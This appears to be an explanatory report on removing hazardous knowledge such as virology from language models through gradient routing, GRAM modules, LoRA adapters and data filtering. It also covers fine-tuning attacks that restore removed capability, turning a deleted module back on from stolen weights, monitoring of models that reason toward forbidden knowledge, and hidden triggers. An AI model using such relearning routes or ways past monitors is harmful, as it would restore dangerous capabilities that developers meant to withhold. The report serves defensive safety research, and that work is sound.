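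With learning rate η, the update in step 3 is

θ ← θ − η · (mask × gradient)

*Gradient Routing* (2024), which describes the general method, lets the developer choose a mask for each token, document or other label.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, g and r. It outputs g for general text and g + r for text about the target, and the right outputs are 4 and 10. Training on general text brings g to 4. Training on text about the target changes only r, which settles at 6. If the developer then deletes r, the model outputs 4 for both kinds of text, as it would if it had never been trained on the target.

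Now suppose the developer failed to label a text about the target, so both weights can learn from it. The model already outputs 10, which is correct, so the gradient is zero and g stays at 4. If the same text had come before r learned anything, it would have pulled g towards 10. Similarly, once labelled texts have made the reserved weights in a real network specialise, those weights may absorb most of what the network learns from unlabelled target texts. But the error in a real network never falls to zero, so some of the knowledge can still reach the general weights.

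Anthropic's *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) builds on the earlier method, which masked the gradients of activations in some layers. Its technique, selective gradient masking, instead masks the gradients of the weights in every layer. This does less harm to other knowledge and keeps more of the target knowledge out of the general weights.

The test compared selective gradient masking with two data filters as ways to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. One filter discarded only biology articles, and a stricter one also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did.

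A perfectly filtered model is the standard for removal, but in practice a filter leaves in articles on other subjects that contain some biology, and the whole model learns from them. The reserved weights may absorb some of that biology, so deleting them could remove more than filtering does. Deleting them could also do damage that a model never trained on biology wouldn't have. Either effect could raise the loss on biology text, so a higher loss doesn't show which one occurred.

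### Adding a removable module for each subject

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Most of them work at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic. Their method is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It adds neurons to the MLP in every layer and divides them into modules, one for each subject. The MLP's output becomes

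core(x) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(x)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is the ordinary MLP, and it is always on.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. Training on this text always updates the module, but updates the general weights (the core, attention and everything else outside the modules) only some of the time, with a 50% chance for each batch in the main experiment. Anthropic's summary simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen on such text. Training on general text always updates the general weights, and in 20% of batches a randomly chosen module is also on and updated. This makes the model's general performance depend less on which modules are on.

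The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and 16 billion tokens of general text. The four target subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The four modules can each be on or off, which gives 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues tested six of them: all off, each module on alone, and all on.

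*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) presents a similar method from about the same time. Roland and colleagues describe it as isolating many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects.

### GRAM and filtered models

Roland and colleagues measure a model's performance by its compute ratio, which compares it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. If the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and reaches the other model's loss at step 5,000, the other model's compute ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means it does as well as the ordinary model.

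They give the fullest figures for a small model with 26 million weights, trained on two million children's stories. Four of the 48 story topics were the targets. For fine-tuning, they used 128 passages from each removed topic:

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
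| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary language, which helps explain the high ratio of 0.77 on removed topics. The filtered models, which serve as reference models, are a better comparison. GRAM matched them before and after fine-tuning, so it met the comparative standard for relearning, though only for this one small amount of training. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, lost almost all of its effect after fine-tuning.

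In the 800-million-weight models, deleting a module also reduced performance on its subject about as much as never training on that subject. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 512 passages from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt's effect mostly disappeared.

This attack used about half a million tokens per subject, nearly 600 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to bring back some of the capability even in filtered models. Their result therefore covers only one attack size, and GRAM could still be less resistant than filtering to a larger attack.

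Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and compared them with filtered models that kept only virology. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, those without a subject fell further behind the ordinary model on that subject, and fine-tuning recovered less of the gap. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the kept subject, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients during training.

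The design of the test partly explains why resistance improved with model size. The attack used the same half-million tokens at every size, while the training data grew with the model. Based on the published token counts, the attack text was equal to about 22% of a subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. A real adversary collecting virology papers would not be limited to a smaller share because the model was larger. Larger models also performed better on the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they fell further behind an ordinary model of their own size.

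### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-weight model. Filtering treated unlabelled text as general, so the model learned the dangerous subjects from it. GRAM turned on every module for unlabelled text and trained all the weights on it. After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, its ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

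Absorption could explain this result, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested the mechanism directly. They also removed labels at random, so every kind of virology text still had plenty of labelled examples. Real classifiers make systematic errors. If one recognised virology in journal articles but always missed it in Russian forum posts, the module would have no labelled forum posts to learn from, and the general weights might learn much more from those posts. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

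### The cost in performance

Modular training may make a model learn each subject less well, because the model has to keep apart subjects that share a great deal of knowledge, and even individual neurons.

The experiments with children's stories support this to some extent. When the general weights never learned from the target topics, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.88 on kept topics. When those weights always learned from the target topics, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 1.04. But removal then nearly failed, with a ratio of 0.97 on the removed topics after fine-tuning, compared with 0.78 under the strictest separation. The developer therefore has to balance performance on the kept material against how well the target topics are removed.

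At the setting in the table, GRAM's general ratio of 0.94 means it wasted about 6% of its training compute. That loss is small for a research model but expensive for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. DEMix, an older modular method with no shared core, scored only 0.25 because each module had to learn basic language separately.

With realistic data, the 800-million-weight GRAM model did nearly as well on general text as the ordinary model. This is encouraging, but the four target subjects made up only 1% of the data, and performance might drop more if a company wanted to separate a tenth of its data. The objection is also weaker for a company that wants several versions of its model, since training five filtered models takes five times as much compute as training one. By contrast, each active GRAM module adds only 10% to the size of the MLPs.

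### What deletion guarantees

Deleting a GRAM module removes its weights, but some of the knowledge may remain in other weights. In the main experiment, the general weights learned directly from about half of the dual-use batches. They also learned from general text while randomly chosen modules were on, so their updates depended partly on what those modules had already learned. They could also learn from any unlabelled target text. The claim that the remaining weights lack the knowledge therefore depends on measurements.

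The LoRA method in the same paper offers a stronger guarantee, though Roland and colleagues don't present it that way. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of extra weights, an adapter, on top of an existing model. They trained a model on general data only, froze it, and trained one adapter for each dangerous subject. Deleting the adapters restores exactly the frozen model. Since that model was never trained on the dangerous data, no attack of any size can recover more from it than from a filtered model.

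GRAM lacks this exactness but has two practical advantages over LoRA. LoRA's performance generally fell when more than one adapter was on, while GRAM's modules worked well together. When half the labels were missing, LoRA also did no better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.85 on removed subjects. So a developer can choose between an exact guarantee that covers only the labelled text and a measured result that also covers some of the text the labels missed. If the labels are poor, the measured result may well be more useful.

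In both cases, the guarantee applies only to a copy without the modules or adapters. A developer can delete them before publishing a model. But a company that serves some customers with the virology module has to keep it on its servers, and anyone who steals the full set of weights can turn it on. Roland and colleagues showed how easy this is by gradually raising a module's weight from 0 to 1, which restored knowledge of the subject to roughly the ordinary model's level.

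Roland and colleagues judged GRAM by how well the trained models predict text, not by whether they can carry out tasks. They didn't test it at the scale of the largest current models, and they don't know how it interacts with the instruction training that turns a language model into an assistant. For example, if a module is on during instruction training, the general weights could learn some of what the module contains. When Anthropic published its summary, it had not used GRAM in any production model and wasn't sure it ever would.

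### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned virology can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers stopped the filtered models from using the abstract, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

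A reference model could use the abstract just as well, so this doesn't count against removal, but it does limit what removal achieves. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right passage gains little from having a model repeat it. That is reassuring for single facts, but less so for a model that can combine hundreds of papers into a plan.

A company with a closed model has a further defence, because it can check what users put in the prompt, which nobody can do once the weights are public. The company could also use the weakness deliberately, by giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users.

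### Knowledge the model works out for itself

A capable enough model might also reconstruct the missing knowledge from what it retains. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective beyond some model size, because very capable models may learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but the largest had only 1.8 billion weights.

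When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge. Someone argued in reply that it would, because the model would need much more computation to work out that knowledge and the developer could monitor it as it did so. Rathi and Radford similarly expect that a monitor will have more to detect if a model has to reason at length about a forbidden subject.

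This is a good argument for closed models, where the developer controls the monitor. For open models, the only remaining barrier is the extra computing, and nobody has measured how much would be needed. The filtering and GRAM experiments tested whether models could predict text and answer questions, but not whether they could rediscover a missing part of virology through a long chain of reasoning. The models had at most 6.9 billion weights, so they would probably be too weak for such a test to be informative.

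### Targets without a boundary

Each GRAM module covers a whole subject. The virology module was trained on virology papers in general, including those useful for making vaccines, so the experiments don't show that training can separate dangerous virology from useful virology. A company that can vet its customers can use GRAM to choose which of them get all the virology knowledge, but a developer who publishes one set of weights has to include the whole subject or leave it out for everyone.

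Behaviours are harder than knowledge to assign to a module or filter out. O'Brien and colleagues tested published models whose developers had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because only a small share of documents contain them, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text.

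GRAM's ability to absorb unlabelled text can't help with a hidden trigger, because the developer has no labelled examples of it to start from.
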